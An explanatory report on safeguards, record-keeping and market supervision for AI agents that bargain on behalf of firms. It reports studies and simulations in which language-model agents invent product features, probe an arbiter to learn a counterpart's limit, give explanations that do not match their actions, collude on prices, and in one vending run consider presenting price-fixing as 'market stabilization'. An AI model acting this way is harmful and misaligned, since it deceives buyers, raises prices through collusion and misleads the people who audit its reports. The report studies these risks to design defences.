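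With this formula, the price can also reveal each side's exact limit to the other, although Cognizant acknowledges only that it may reveal some information. A buyer that reported $1,000 and sees a price of $955 can double the price and subtract $1,000 to get the seller's floor, $910. The buyer learns this before approving the purchase, so it could ask for a new negotiation with a ceiling of $911. In its later hotel demonstration, Cognizant restricts repeated negotiations on identical terms to prevent such probing, but an agent might still get around the restriction by asking for a slightly different booking.

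The formula also doesn't cover quality, timing or cancellation terms, and any change in requirements requires a new deal. Both sides have to trust whoever runs the arbiter, and a fault in the arbiter could stop all their trades at once. Cognizant calls it a "minimum viable implementation".

### Penalties when nobody can check the truth

An arbiter can't tell whether wheat is dry, but the buyers who receive it can complain. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that relies only on such complaints. They simulated a marketplace where language models wrote product listings for competing merchants. Under competitive pressure, the models invented 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest.

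The platform in the simulation never learns which claims are true. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. After each round, the platform lowers a merchant's reputation by

*c* × (1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − *t*)

where *D* is the merchant's complaint rate, *r* is its current reputation from 0 to 1, *t* is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, and *c* sets the overall severity.

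If most sellers are honest, their complaint rates cluster around the rate of mistaken complaints, so the platform can estimate that rate without checking any products. In the main simulation, the rate of mistaken complaints was 5%, and the platform forgave complaint rates up to 7.5%. It does not penalise a seller with a 6% complaint rate, but it penalises one with a 20% rate for the excess 12.5 points. For the same excess, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with no reputation. The larger penalty compensates for buyers scrutinising trusted sellers less and therefore complaining less often when misled.

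Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under each of three established methods of tracking complaints. Dishonest sellers lost sales as their reputations fell, which protected buyers even if the sellers kept lying.

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants' agents wrote. They became more honest only when software added a note to the agent's input after a fall in reputation. The note said that the last change to the listing had hurt sales and told the agent to reverse it, without mentioning honesty. Combined with the penalty and a lasting reminder, the note cut the share of invented claims by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two commercial ones. A generic note about reviewing the listing had almost no effect. A real platform can impose the penalty, but the merchant controls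 the agent and would have to add the note.

Yang and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also found that the penalty stops working when genuine complaints are barely more common than mistaken ones. A careful liar can invent only a few features and stay within the margin the penalty forgives.

One buyer's complaints are too few for such a rule. If the mill receives 12 deliveries a year from an honest merchant and complains by mistake 5% of the time, there is a 46% chance of at least one mistaken complaint. One complaint in 12 is 8.3%, which is above the 7.5% that is forgiven. Many buyers would have to pool their complaints, which again requires a third party. Buyers also can't use complaints to punish a merchant for bluffing about its price limit, because they seldom find out.

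An accurate reputation helps only if agents act on it sensibly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another. By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments.

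Agreement didn't rise significantly when the agents received these scores without instructions on how to use them. The four honest agents could always have outvoted the saboteur, and every game had a deal that all four could accept. Many deals failed because one honest agent held out for more while the saboteur also voted no. This agent rarely noticed that its own vote was decisive.

Explicit guidance on using the scores raised agreement by up to 23 percentage points with Grok 4.1 Fast and up to 16 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Gemini's agreement rate didn't change significantly in the main setting. The same guidance with random scores produced no significant gain, so the improvement also depended on the information in the scores.

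The mill and the merchant don't need anyone else's vote, so this problem doesn't arise between them. The mill should still give its agent a specific rule for merchants with poor reputations, rather than telling it to "be careful with unreliable merchants" and leaving it to work out what to do. For example, the agent could insist on paying only after inspection if a merchant has made two late deliveries in the past year.

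### Choosing safeguards for a deal

Every agent that can commit money should have a limit on total spending in code, because the mill can add one without anyone else's consent. The choice of further safeguards depends on three questions:

1. *How much could one mistake cost?* If the expected loss is greater than the cost of a review, a person should approve the final terms. If the loss could threaten the business, the agent should have no power to commit at all.
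2. *Can software read every term that matters?* If so, use structured offers, and a checking platform if both firms already accept one. An arbiter makes sense only if price is the last open term. If important terms need prose, a person should read them.
3. *Will the parties deal again, or will other buyers hear about a bad deal?* If so, keep a record of past conduct and tell the agent how to use it. Otherwise, rely on inspection, payment on delivery or a bank guarantee.

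| Deal | Stakes | Standardised? | Repeat dealing? | Reasonable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used bicycle for $65 | Low | No | Unlikely | Spending limit, and inspection before payment |
| Hotel room for $400 | Moderate | Mostly | Unlikely with the same hotel | Spending limit, competing offers through an arbiter, pooled complaints |
| Monthly wheat order for $23,000 | High | Yes | Likely | Delivered-cost limit, structured order, approval, record of past deliveries |
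| Three-year cleaning contract | High | No | Built into the contract | Spending limit, structured price and dates, human review of the full contract |
| One-off machine from an unknown seller for $2 million | Very high | No | Unlikely | Agent with no power to commit, inspection, bank guarantee |

The monthly wheat order doesn't need an arbiter, because the exchange price already gives both firms a fair reference. If the mill didn't trust any of the merchants and wanted a neutral price, a checked record and a guarantee of delivery, it would do better to buy on the exchange than to arrange those services itself.

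## Recording a deal and reconstructing it afterwards

When a deal goes wrong, someone has to find out what the agents agreed to. An exchange keeps one record of each trade, and neither trader can edit it. Two agents that bargain directly leave two records, and each belongs to a firm that might gain by changing it.

### What an exchange records

When a broker buys wheat futures for the mill, the exchange's computers record the order in a series of short entries. Each entry contains the broker's member number, the time, the contract, the quantity and the price. If the mill changes the price or cancels the order, the exchange adds a new entry and keeps the old one. When the matching program pairs the order with a seller's, it adds an entry containing both order numbers. An investigator can start from the trade and trace either order back through its earlier entries.

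Share trades are harder to trace, because one order may pass through several brokers and reach several exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, therefore required a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It covers shares and share options but not futures, so the mill's wheat trades don't appear in it.

Suppose an investor orders 500 shares from one broker, which passes the order to another, which sends an order for 300 shares to one exchange and 200 to a second. Every firm reports when it receives, passes on, changes, cancels or carries out the order, using its own order number. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the database links these numbers in a "daisy chain" and gives the whole chain a single identifier. Firms must also synchronise their clocks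 and report times to the millisecond or finer, according to the SEC, so that investigators can put events at different firms in order.

The database no longer has to collect customers' names and addresses, under an amendment the SEC approved in January 2026. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades across several brokers through a coded identifier, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name.

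Keeping these records is expensive. The original 2016 plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The 2026 budget was cut to about $156 million. One saving comes from deleting data more than three years old (Markets Media, *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years*, 2026).

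On 20 November, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the consolidated audit trail (CAT) database and fund it with money from Congress. Twenty-nine organisations, nearly all of them exchanges, now own it jointly. Firms would still report substantially the same information, and National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that existing duties apply while the proposal is pending. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, written before the formal proposal, said changes were unlikely until late 2027.

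### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

The SEC wanted such a database partly because of the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the main American share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon recovered. More than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60%, and some that had been trading at $30 or more then sold for a penny.

Within two weeks of the flash crash on 6 May 2010, investigators had examined prices and times for over 19 billion traded shares and the best quotes for over 7,800 securities, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010). But CFTC and SEC (2010) stressed in their first report that the review was still preliminary. They published that report on 18 May and the final one on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

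In between, SEC staff were trying to rebuild the *order books*, the lists of orders waiting to trade at each moment. Many people suspected that buyers had suddenly withdrawn, which a list of completed trades can't show. According to the SEC's account in the Federal Register (2012), the two main problems with the audit trails of the time were that staff couldn't reliably remove duplicate orders and couldn't put events from different sources in sequence.

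The SEC took nearly five months to combine order data from four exchanges, more than 5.3 billion records in all, and the result still covered only an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders. The CFTC had finished a second-by-second analysis of the main share-index futures contract by early July. That contract had a single order book, whereas the SEC had to combine several exchanges' records for thousands of shares. The combined data showed an important sequence, in which buyers disappeared from the futures market before they disappeared from the share market.

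The final report traced the May 6 flash crash to a trader who was selling 75,000 futures contracts as a hedge. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. Economists were still testing explanations of the crash years later. An order book can show heavy selling, but not how much of the fall that selling caused or why the trader chose such a crude program.

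In one audit system in use before the CAT, about 0.5% of daily events remained unmatched in the winter of 2011–12, typically because one firm reported sending an order that another firm never reported receiving. Neither firm corrected the mismatch. This happened even though the firms were regulated and filed in a common format, and the system ran more than 152 checks on every order event. When two AI agents each keep a log in their own format, their records are much harder to match.

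### A dispute over 200 laptops

Suppose a school district's agent buys 200 laptops from a dealer's agent for $840 each. Fourteen months later, the screens start to fail. The district says the dealer's agent promised a three-year warranty, but the dealer says it sold the laptops with its standard one-year warranty. The dealer normally charges $60 a laptop for the two extra years, so the promise would have been worth $12,000.

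Both sides kept logs. In the district's log, its agent offers $840 a laptop "with three-year cover", and the dealer's agent replies, "Three years is fine, happy to proceed." In the dealer's log, the reply is just "Happy to proceed." Both logs contain the order that followed, which specifies "standard warranty".

An auditor must answer seven questions to settle this. The table compares the evidence with the records a typical exchange keeps of a trade.

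| Question | Exchange record | The two firms' logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Member and order numbers that lead to a customer | The agents' names, perhaps with digital signatures |
| With what authority? | The member answers for orders under its number | Each side's mandate, if it kept a copy and will disclose it |
| What did they say? | Orders in fixed fields | Full messages, but in two different versions |
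| Was it an acceptance? | A match under published rules | A matter of interpretation |
| Which model and instructions did each side use? | Usually nothing | Perhaps a model name and a saved prompt |
| Why did the agent agree? | Nothing | Working notes that may be misleading |
| What did others pay? | Every trade in the same contract | Only each firm's own deals |

The exchange leaves two of these questions almost unanswered. That seldom matters in a dispute over a trade, because the exchange's rules hold a trader to its order whatever its reason. But in the laptop dispute, the instructions and the reasons might be the best available evidence of what the dealer's agent wrote.

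### Who acted, and with what authority

The dealer's sales agent may have left the warranty decision to a second agent, run by an outside warranty company, which consulted a third agent about the price of screens. The dealer's log may contain only the answer it received. The auditor then needs records from companies that never dealt with the district and may have no duty to help.

The auditor still has to connect those records. Suppose the warranty company's agent answered "three years, for $60 extra" and the sales agent left out the price when passing this on. The sales agent would be at fault, but if the warranty agent had never given the price, the fault would lie with the warranty company. To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs a record of each handover that includes the request, the answer and the limits the first agent set.

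Names don't reliably identify who took part in a deal. According to the Federal Register, SEC staff had difficulty tracing customers across brokers before the CAT because the same customer could appear under several names. A dealer may also run 50 copies of one sales agent under a single name, each with slightly different instructions. An identifier for the firm shows who is responsible, but the auditor also needs an identifier for the copy that handled the deal.

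The dealer might say that its agent had authority to offer only the one-year warranty. The promise could still bind the dealer if the district had good reason to believe it. To check the dealer's claim, the auditor needs the mandate as it stood on the day of the sale, because the dealer could have written a stricter one afterwards.

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment that preserves much of this evidence. Each simulated person has an agent, private files, software tools and rules about what the agent may share or approve. In the bargaining tasks, a buyer, a seller and an approver have to complete a valid sale. All messages pass through a gateway, and the system logs them along with tool use, changes to files, approvals and the final state of everyone's records.

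This lets an investigator trace a harmful sale to a cause such as an approval from the wrong person, a missing consent or a mandate that didn't cover the purchase. Wang and colleagues score harm separately from success, because a sale can go through even if the buyer's agent leaks its budget. A sale can also fail without any attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at bargaining, completed 68.3% of its runs.

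### What they said, and whether it was an acceptance

The two logs of the laptop deal contain different replies. The district may have added the words "Three years is fine", or the dealer may have deleted them. It is also possible that neither side altered its log, and that the dealer's software saved a first draft of the message but sent a revised one. Each log is an ordinary file on its owner's computer, so neither can show which version crossed the network. The operator of a shared messaging service might have kept a copy, but these agents connected directly, so nobody else saw the message.

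The meaning would be in doubt even if both logs contained the same words. "Three years is fine" could mean that the dealer included the warranty in the price, or that the district could buy it separately. The later order for a "standard warranty" might have replaced that message, or the agents might have used "standard" to mean the cover they had just discussed. An exchange avoids this problem because the contract fixes the terms and a match counts as acceptance.

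Researchers who study bargaining agents have the same difficulty. Zhu and colleagues relied on GPT-4o to recognise deals, and Albayaydh and Zhao's software missed two real ones. A few such errors don't much change an average over thousands of negotiations. But the district and the dealer care about only one deal, and whichever side loses will say that the model misread it.

### Which model, and why it agreed

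The dealer's log might name the model but not its version. AI companies update their models, sometimes under an unchanged name, and retire old ones. Fourteen months later, the version used to sell the laptops may no longer be available. The auditor also needs the agent's instructions, its settings and any documents it looked up. If the dealer's catalogue mistakenly listed three-year cover as standard that week, that error is a more likely reason for the promise than anything in the model.

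Rerunning the conversation may not reproduce it. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and small differences in how the provider's hardware processes a request can change the output even when that randomness is switched off. The trading program in the *Quoine* case had no such randomness.

Repeated runs still provide some evidence. Suppose the dealer has kept everything, and the auditor repeats the last exchange 100 times. If the agent promises three years of cover in 30 of the runs, the reply in the district's log is believable, although the test can't show that the agent wrote it on the day. If the agent never makes the promise in 1,000 runs, the logged reply is harder to believe, and the district has more to explain.

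The model generates the agent's working notes in the same way as its messages, and they don't necessarily show what led to its decision. If the notes contain the sentence "include three-year cover to close the sale before the quarter ends", an auditor can't assume that this was the reason for the decision. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, for instance, Claude Sonnet 5's explanations mostly recommended rejecting the loss-making offers it tried to accept.

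A better test is to remove the suspected cause. The auditor could delete the quarterly sales target from the instructions and run the exchange another 100 times. If the number of promises falls from 30 to 5, the target probably makes the agent more likely to promise a warranty. This is evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but the auditor still has to infer what happened in the original conversation.

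Experimenters have much more information. GPT-5.2 had both sides' price limits when it scored agents' honesty in the grocery negotiations. In *WeClawArena*, a language model judges after each run whether an attack succeeded. It receives the transcript, the tool calls, each owner's relevant rules and a description of the attack the researchers planted. It counts an attack as successful only if harm occurred and the evidence links that harm to the attack. The researchers left out runs with missing evidence.

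The laptop auditor has none of these advantages. Neither firm wants to reveal its price limit, especially to the other. Nobody can tell the auditor in advance whether one agent manipulated the other, and the auditor can't drop the case just because a log is missing.

### What others paid, and which records belong together

The price could help settle the dispute. If the dealer sold the same laptop to other schools that month for $780 with one year of cover and $840 with three, the district's price suggests it paid for the longer warranty. But the dealer's other sales are confidential, unlike trades on an exchange, and if the auditor asks for examples, the dealer can choose which invoices to hand over. A duty to report private deals would help only if the reports included the warranty as well as the price.

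The auditor also has to find this deal's records among all the others. The district may file it under a purchase order number, the dealer under a sales number and the bank under a payment reference. The SEC says that linking records from different sources requires shared "key fields". The date and the amount will probably be enough to identify a single order of $168,000, but not if the dealer sells ten laptops at $840 each to dozens of schools on the same day.

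The problem grows quickly with the number of agents. Each of 1,000 agents could talk to 999 others, and each channel has two ends, so there are

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

possible private channels. The same agents would need only 1,000 connections to one exchange. Most of the private channels would never carry a message. But if each agent dealt with just 20 others, there would still be 10,000 channels in use, and an auditor would have to match the logs from both ends of each one.

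### Making a log hard to alter

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. Software can use hashes to chain the entries in a log together. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, do this for bargaining agents. Each entry contains the time, the type of decision, the information the agent had, its stated reasoning and the outcome. The hash of entry *i* is

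*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *H* is the program that computes the hash, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the content of the entry, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text together. Because each hash depends on the one before, deleting "Three years is fine" from the 14th entry changes the 14th hash and every later one.

The chain alone wouldn't stop the dealer, who could delete the words and recompute all the later hashes. Someone else has to hold a hash from before the change. In Roy and Singh's design, the agent periodically publishes a hash on a public blockchain. The dealer could still rewrite any entries made since the last publication.

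The published hash comes from a *Merkle tree*. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. The dealer can prove that one entry was among 1,024 by supplying only that entry and ten hashes, so it can show the auditor the message about the warranty and keep the rest of the conversation confidential. The software should add a random string to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "$840" and check the guess against its hash.

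A hash chain of this kind protects one firm's log, so the district and the dealer could each have an intact log with a different message in it. *Countersigning* prevents this by having each agent sign every message it sends and include a hash of the conversation so far. When the district's agent replies to "Three years is fine", its signed reply contains a hash that covers those words. The dealer's software compares the hash with its own copy and stops if they differ, so the two sides discover the problem within seconds instead of 14 months later.

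The last message needs special treatment because nobody replies to it. The two firms can agree in advance that there is no deal until both have signed the same final hash. If one side withholds its signature, the other knows it can't rely on the agreement.

The firms can also deposit the record with a third party, such as an archiving company. Depositing only the final hash takes little storage and reveals nothing, but it doesn't help if both firms lose their logs. An encrypted copy of the whole transcript would still be readable after such a loss, as long as someone keeps the key.

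| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain on the dealer's computer | Careless edits | A complete rewrite by the dealer |
| Hash chain with published hashes | Later changes to entries the hashes cover | Anything the dealer never logged |
| Countersigned transcript | Two versions of the same conversation | A promise made by telephone |
| Encrypted copy with a third party | Loss or destruction of both firms' logs | False statements in the original |

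These methods prove what the software recorded and, with outside hashes, roughly when, but not that the record is complete or true. If the dealer's agent called refurbished laptops new, a hash chain would show only that the claim hadn't been changed since it was recorded. Roy and Singh report that users' trust scores were 27% higher when decision trails were available, but people may trust a trail without being able to tell whether anything is missing from it.

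Roy and Singh's design also helps establish which software was running. Each agent runs in a protected part of its device's processor, which reports a hash of the agent's code, and the other side checks the hash against a public register. This adds 45 milliseconds to a session. The hash is more convincing evidence than a model name in a log, but the method suits their system because the whole agent runs on the user's device. Most firms rent a large model, so the provider would have to confirm which version answered.

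A *zero-knowledge proof* is a calculation that shows that a number meets a condition without revealing the number. In Roy and Singh's system, every offer also comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within the agent's limits. Each proof takes 80 milliseconds to produce on a fast device. The district could use the same method to show an auditor that $840 was within its budget without revealing the budget. However, the proof only checks the price against the limit entered in the software, which may not be the limit the school board approved.

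### Why a text log can be better than an order book

An auditor may learn more from a good log of a private deal than from an exchange's files. An order book contains prices, quantities and times, while an agent's log can also contain every rejected offer, every claim about the goods, each question to the principal and the documents the agent consulted. If two purchasing managers had settled the warranty by telephone, there might be no record. With a countersigned transcript, the auditor could quickly check whether the dealer's agent had written "Three years is fine".

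This argument is strong when two known parties dispute a single deal and both have kept their logs, or a court can make them produce what they have. It is weaker when an investigator wants to compare thousands of deals, because nobody holds all the logs and prose is hard to put into a table. Conversation also seems to be awkward for the CAT, the share-trading database. The SEC has already changed the CAT's requirements in areas including spoken dealing on exchange floors and electronic quote requests that nobody can accept immediately.

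Detailed logs also do more harm if they are stolen. A thief who copies the dealer's agent logs might learn the dealer's lowest price for every customer, its sales targets and which arguments work on its agents, whereas an exchange's order file shows only what people traded. The dealer should store working notes and price limits separately from the messages, under tighter access controls, and hand over only what a dispute requires.

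### A minimum record

For the laptop deal, the two firms would need to keep at least the following:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Deal identifier | One number that both firms, their sub-agents and the bank attach to every message, order and payment |
| Parties | The legal names of the district and the dealer, and an identifier for each copy of an agent or sub-agent that took part |
| Authority | Each side's mandate, with a hash deposited before the talks began |
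| Messages | Everything either agent sent to the other, with the sender's signature and a time from a synchronised clock |
| Final terms | Quantity, price, delivery and warranty in separate fields, signed by both sides, and a statement that these terms replace all earlier messages |
| Software | The exact model version, settings and instructions, and the documents and tool results the agent received |
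| Approvals | Who approved the deal, when, and the text that person saw |
| Proof against changes | A final hash that both sides have signed and deposited with a third party |

The firms should keep these records for the three years of the disputed warranty, plus the time the law allows for bringing a claim. The CAT's three-year limit would be too short, because a screen might fail in the 36th month.

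The signed final terms are the most valuable part of the record. If the order had included a field for warranty length and both agents had signed "36 months", the district would have needed little other evidence to make its case. For a sale as small as a $65 bicycle, it is enough to keep the names, the messages and the final terms.

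## Supervising a market made of private deals

A signed transcript can settle a dispute over 200 laptops, but someone would have to compare many deals to discover that the dealer's agent charges small schools more than large ones, or that three dealers' agents have agreed not to undercut each other. Nobody holds all the records needed for that comparison.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the dangers of interacting AI systems into three categories: *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together; *conflict* between agents with different goals; and *collusion*, in which agents cooperate at someone else's expense. It also lists conditions that make these failures more likely, including unequal information, network effects and unstable feedback. A steady run of slightly bad deals doesn't fit any of the three categories well, because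 the agents did reach deals and may have followed their instructions.

The evidence differs a good deal between mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Observed with AI agents | Observed in other markets | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small systematic losses | Buyers with weaker models paid about 2% more in simulations | Small investors pay the highest bond markups | The total loss in a real market |
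| Individual price discrimination | Sellers' agents asked for more after learning a budget | Car dealers quoted higher prices to Black customers | Agents doing this on a large scale |
| Shared errors | Different models often give the same wrong answer | Funds with similar strategies lost money together in 2007 | A whole market mispriced by agents |
| Collusion | Sellers' agents kept prices high in simulations | Cartels in many industries | Collusion between agents in live markets |
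| Hidden chains of obligations | Nothing yet | The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 | A failure that spreads through agents' contracts |

### Losses that no buyer can see

If buyers' agents overpay by 2% on 100,000 cars at $20,000 each, each buyer loses $400 and the sellers gain $40 million. The 2% comes from simulated sales, so the $40 million is only an illustration. The overpayment is a transfer from buyers to sellers, since the cars still go to people who want them.

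A buyer is unlikely to notice the $400 because prices for similar used cars vary by more than that, but a supervisor with enough records could find it easily. Suppose the prices of comparable cars typically differ from their average by $1,500. Comparing about 220 purchases made by one model with 220 made by another would give an 80% chance of detecting a $400 gap. The supervisor needs a representative sample and a way to tell which cars are comparable, but not all 100,000 records.

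The loss would fall on whoever has the weaker agent. That might be people who use a free model, if Anthropic's experiments better describe the market, or people who write poor instructions, if those of Imas and colleagues do. A subsidy for better models would help only in the first case.

### A different price for every buyer

An agent that bargains privately can charge each buyer whatever that buyer will accept. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) studies a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once through separate sealed channels, an arrangement it describes as central to marketplaces such as eBay.

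Suppose a dealer has three identical cars that cost it $20,000 each, and three buyers would pay up to $22,000, $24,000 and $27,000. With one posted price, the dealer earns most by charging $24,000. It sells two cars for a profit of $8,000, the buyer with the $27,000 limit saves $3,000, and the buyer with the $22,000 limit goes without. If the dealer's agent could discover each buyer's limit and charge exactly that, it would sell all three cars for a profit of $13,000, and the buyers would save nothing. Banning individual prices would therefore preserve the $3,000 saving but leave one buyer without a car.

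Real agents can't read buyers' limits this precisely, but sellers can guess them from a postcode, a deadline or a writing style. Human dealers have made such guesses in ways the law forbids. Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent trained testers to bargain for new cars in the Chicago area, all following the same script. Dealers' final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than those to white men. An agent could in theory protect its principal from this by withholding the principal's identity, unless its instructions or requests reveal the same information.

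### When many agents make the same mistake

If 10,000 agents each misjudge a car's value by about $400, independently and in random directions, the average of their estimates is off by about $4. If they all run on one model that overvalues the car by $400, the average is off by $400. The sellers' agents may share the mistake, and then the price rises and neither side has a reason to object.

Agents that run on different models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The questions were exam-style and didn't involve valuations, so pricing errors could overlap more or less often than that.

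Traders who react in the same way can also make a market unstable. In August 2007, several investment funds that traded shares by similar formulas lost heavily within days, as one fund's sales pushed down the prices of what the others owned. Aldridge cites research that found high-speed traders didn't start the 2010 flash crash but made it worse. A crash of this kind is less likely in two-party bargaining, which is slower and has no single public price for everyone to react to. Some of the risk would return if agents all looked up the same reference price.

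### Collusion without a word

The best-studied market-wide danger is that sellers' agents keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents sold similar products to simulated customers for 300 periods. In each period, the agents set their prices at the same time and then saw both prices. They couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions told them to maximise long-run profit but didn't mention cooperation.

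The demand formula in the paper shows what was at stake. For a product that costs $1 to make, these are each seller's profits per period:

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (competitive) | $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| $1.92 (what a monopolist would charge) | $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 |

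A seller that cuts its price from $1.92 to $1.66 gains about $7 in that period. If its rival retaliates and both end up at $1.47, the seller loses about $11 in every later period. A patient seller therefore keeps its price at $1.92.

The GPT-4 agents behaved much like this. When their instructions repeated that long-run profit was important, their total profits came close to the monopoly level. When the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, the agents charged less, but still more than the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then rewound the simulations and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's notes, which made it charge more. They report that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

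Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily this breaks down, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one told to seek quick profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| One agent and one simpler learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
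| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, although three sellers charged more than two did. A difference in model size didn't help buyers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues found that their result held when the firms used different kinds of pricing agents, so a mixture of programs may not be a reliable safeguard.

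The way a firm connects a model to its prices can also affect how competitive those prices are. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets for identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead saw a summary of their own profits and occasionally updated a range of likely prices. They conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and the prompt could miss the cause of high prices.

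All three experiments used posted prices that competitors could see, with no exchange and no bargaining. Silent collusion should be harder in direct bargaining, where agents see less of their competitors' pricing. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels struggle to detect members who secretly cut prices, and a merchant's agent can cut its price for one mill without any other merchant finding out. However, agents that can message their competitors could coordinate that way instead.

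### Collusion by agreement

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers communicate, but in a market run through a central venue rather than private deals. Five buyers valued a lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80. An auction program matched bids with asks over 30 rounds, and in some sessions the sellers could message one another before each round.

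| Condition | Average trade price | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't message each other | $87.71 | $86.18–$89.69 |
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | $88.06–$92.87 |
| With messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $85.15–$87.30 |
| With messages and a demand for high margins | $96.26 | $95.84–$96.60 |
| With messages, an overseer and the demand | $96.16 | $95.65–$96.55 |

Messages led sellers to ask for higher prices and to coordinate more in their planning notes, but the price ranges with and without messages overlap. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, probably because they held out for prices that buyers refused. A note from the chief executive that demanded high margins and threatened to shut the agent down had a much clearer effect. Once sellers had that note, warning them that an overseer was reading their messages did not lower prices.

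With five buyers and five sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear this market. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is the midpoint, but a price of $96 alone doesn't prove collusion, and the comparison between conditions is better evidence.

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that in a smaller auction, with three buyers and three sellers, every model tested used the message channel to agree on price floors. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that simulated sellers of several goods divided the market among themselves. A supervisor would find this division harder to spot than equal prices, because each customer hears from only one seller.

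The simulations closest to direct bargaining come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Its agents operate competing vending machines and can email one another directly, without an exchange. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a related business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal in its notes and later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

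These agreements often collapsed. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a later run in which the agents paid $1.50 for each drink. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that across all runs, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The agents had a strong reason to cheat because the task rewarded each for earning more than the others. Ordinary firms want high profits whether or not a rival earns more, so their agents might keep such agreements longer. Verifiable price limits could help an honest buyer commit to a final offer, but they could also help a cartel stop its members from cheating.

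Reading messages isn't enough to detect collusion, because agents can collude without exchanging any, as they did in Fish and colleagues' study. Messages can also suggest collusion that the agents don't carry out. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents secret channels during cooperative tasks and found that the agents often planned to collude but then took actions that didn't follow the plan. A supervisor therefore needs both the conversations and the prices.

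Firms can reduce the risk of collusion themselves. Keppo and colleagues found that explicit instructions to avoid collusion affected how agents priced. A sales agent's mandate should therefore forbid it to discuss prices with competitors, and separate code can block its messages to them.

### Obligations that nobody sees whole

A mill might have its agent buy wheat from three merchants to spread its supply risk. Each contract looks safe, but the mill doesn't know that all three merchants' agents have covered their sales with wheat from the same farmers' cooperative, two of them through other dealers. If the cooperative's silo floods, all three merchants default at once.

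No published experiment seems to have shown this kind of failure among bargaining agents, but it has happened in finance. Archegos, a family investment firm, used private contracts called swaps to bet on a few companies' shares. It dealt with several banks, and each could see only its own contracts. When the shares fell in March 2021, the banks discovered how much Archegos owed the others, and Credit Suisse alone lost about $5.5 billion.

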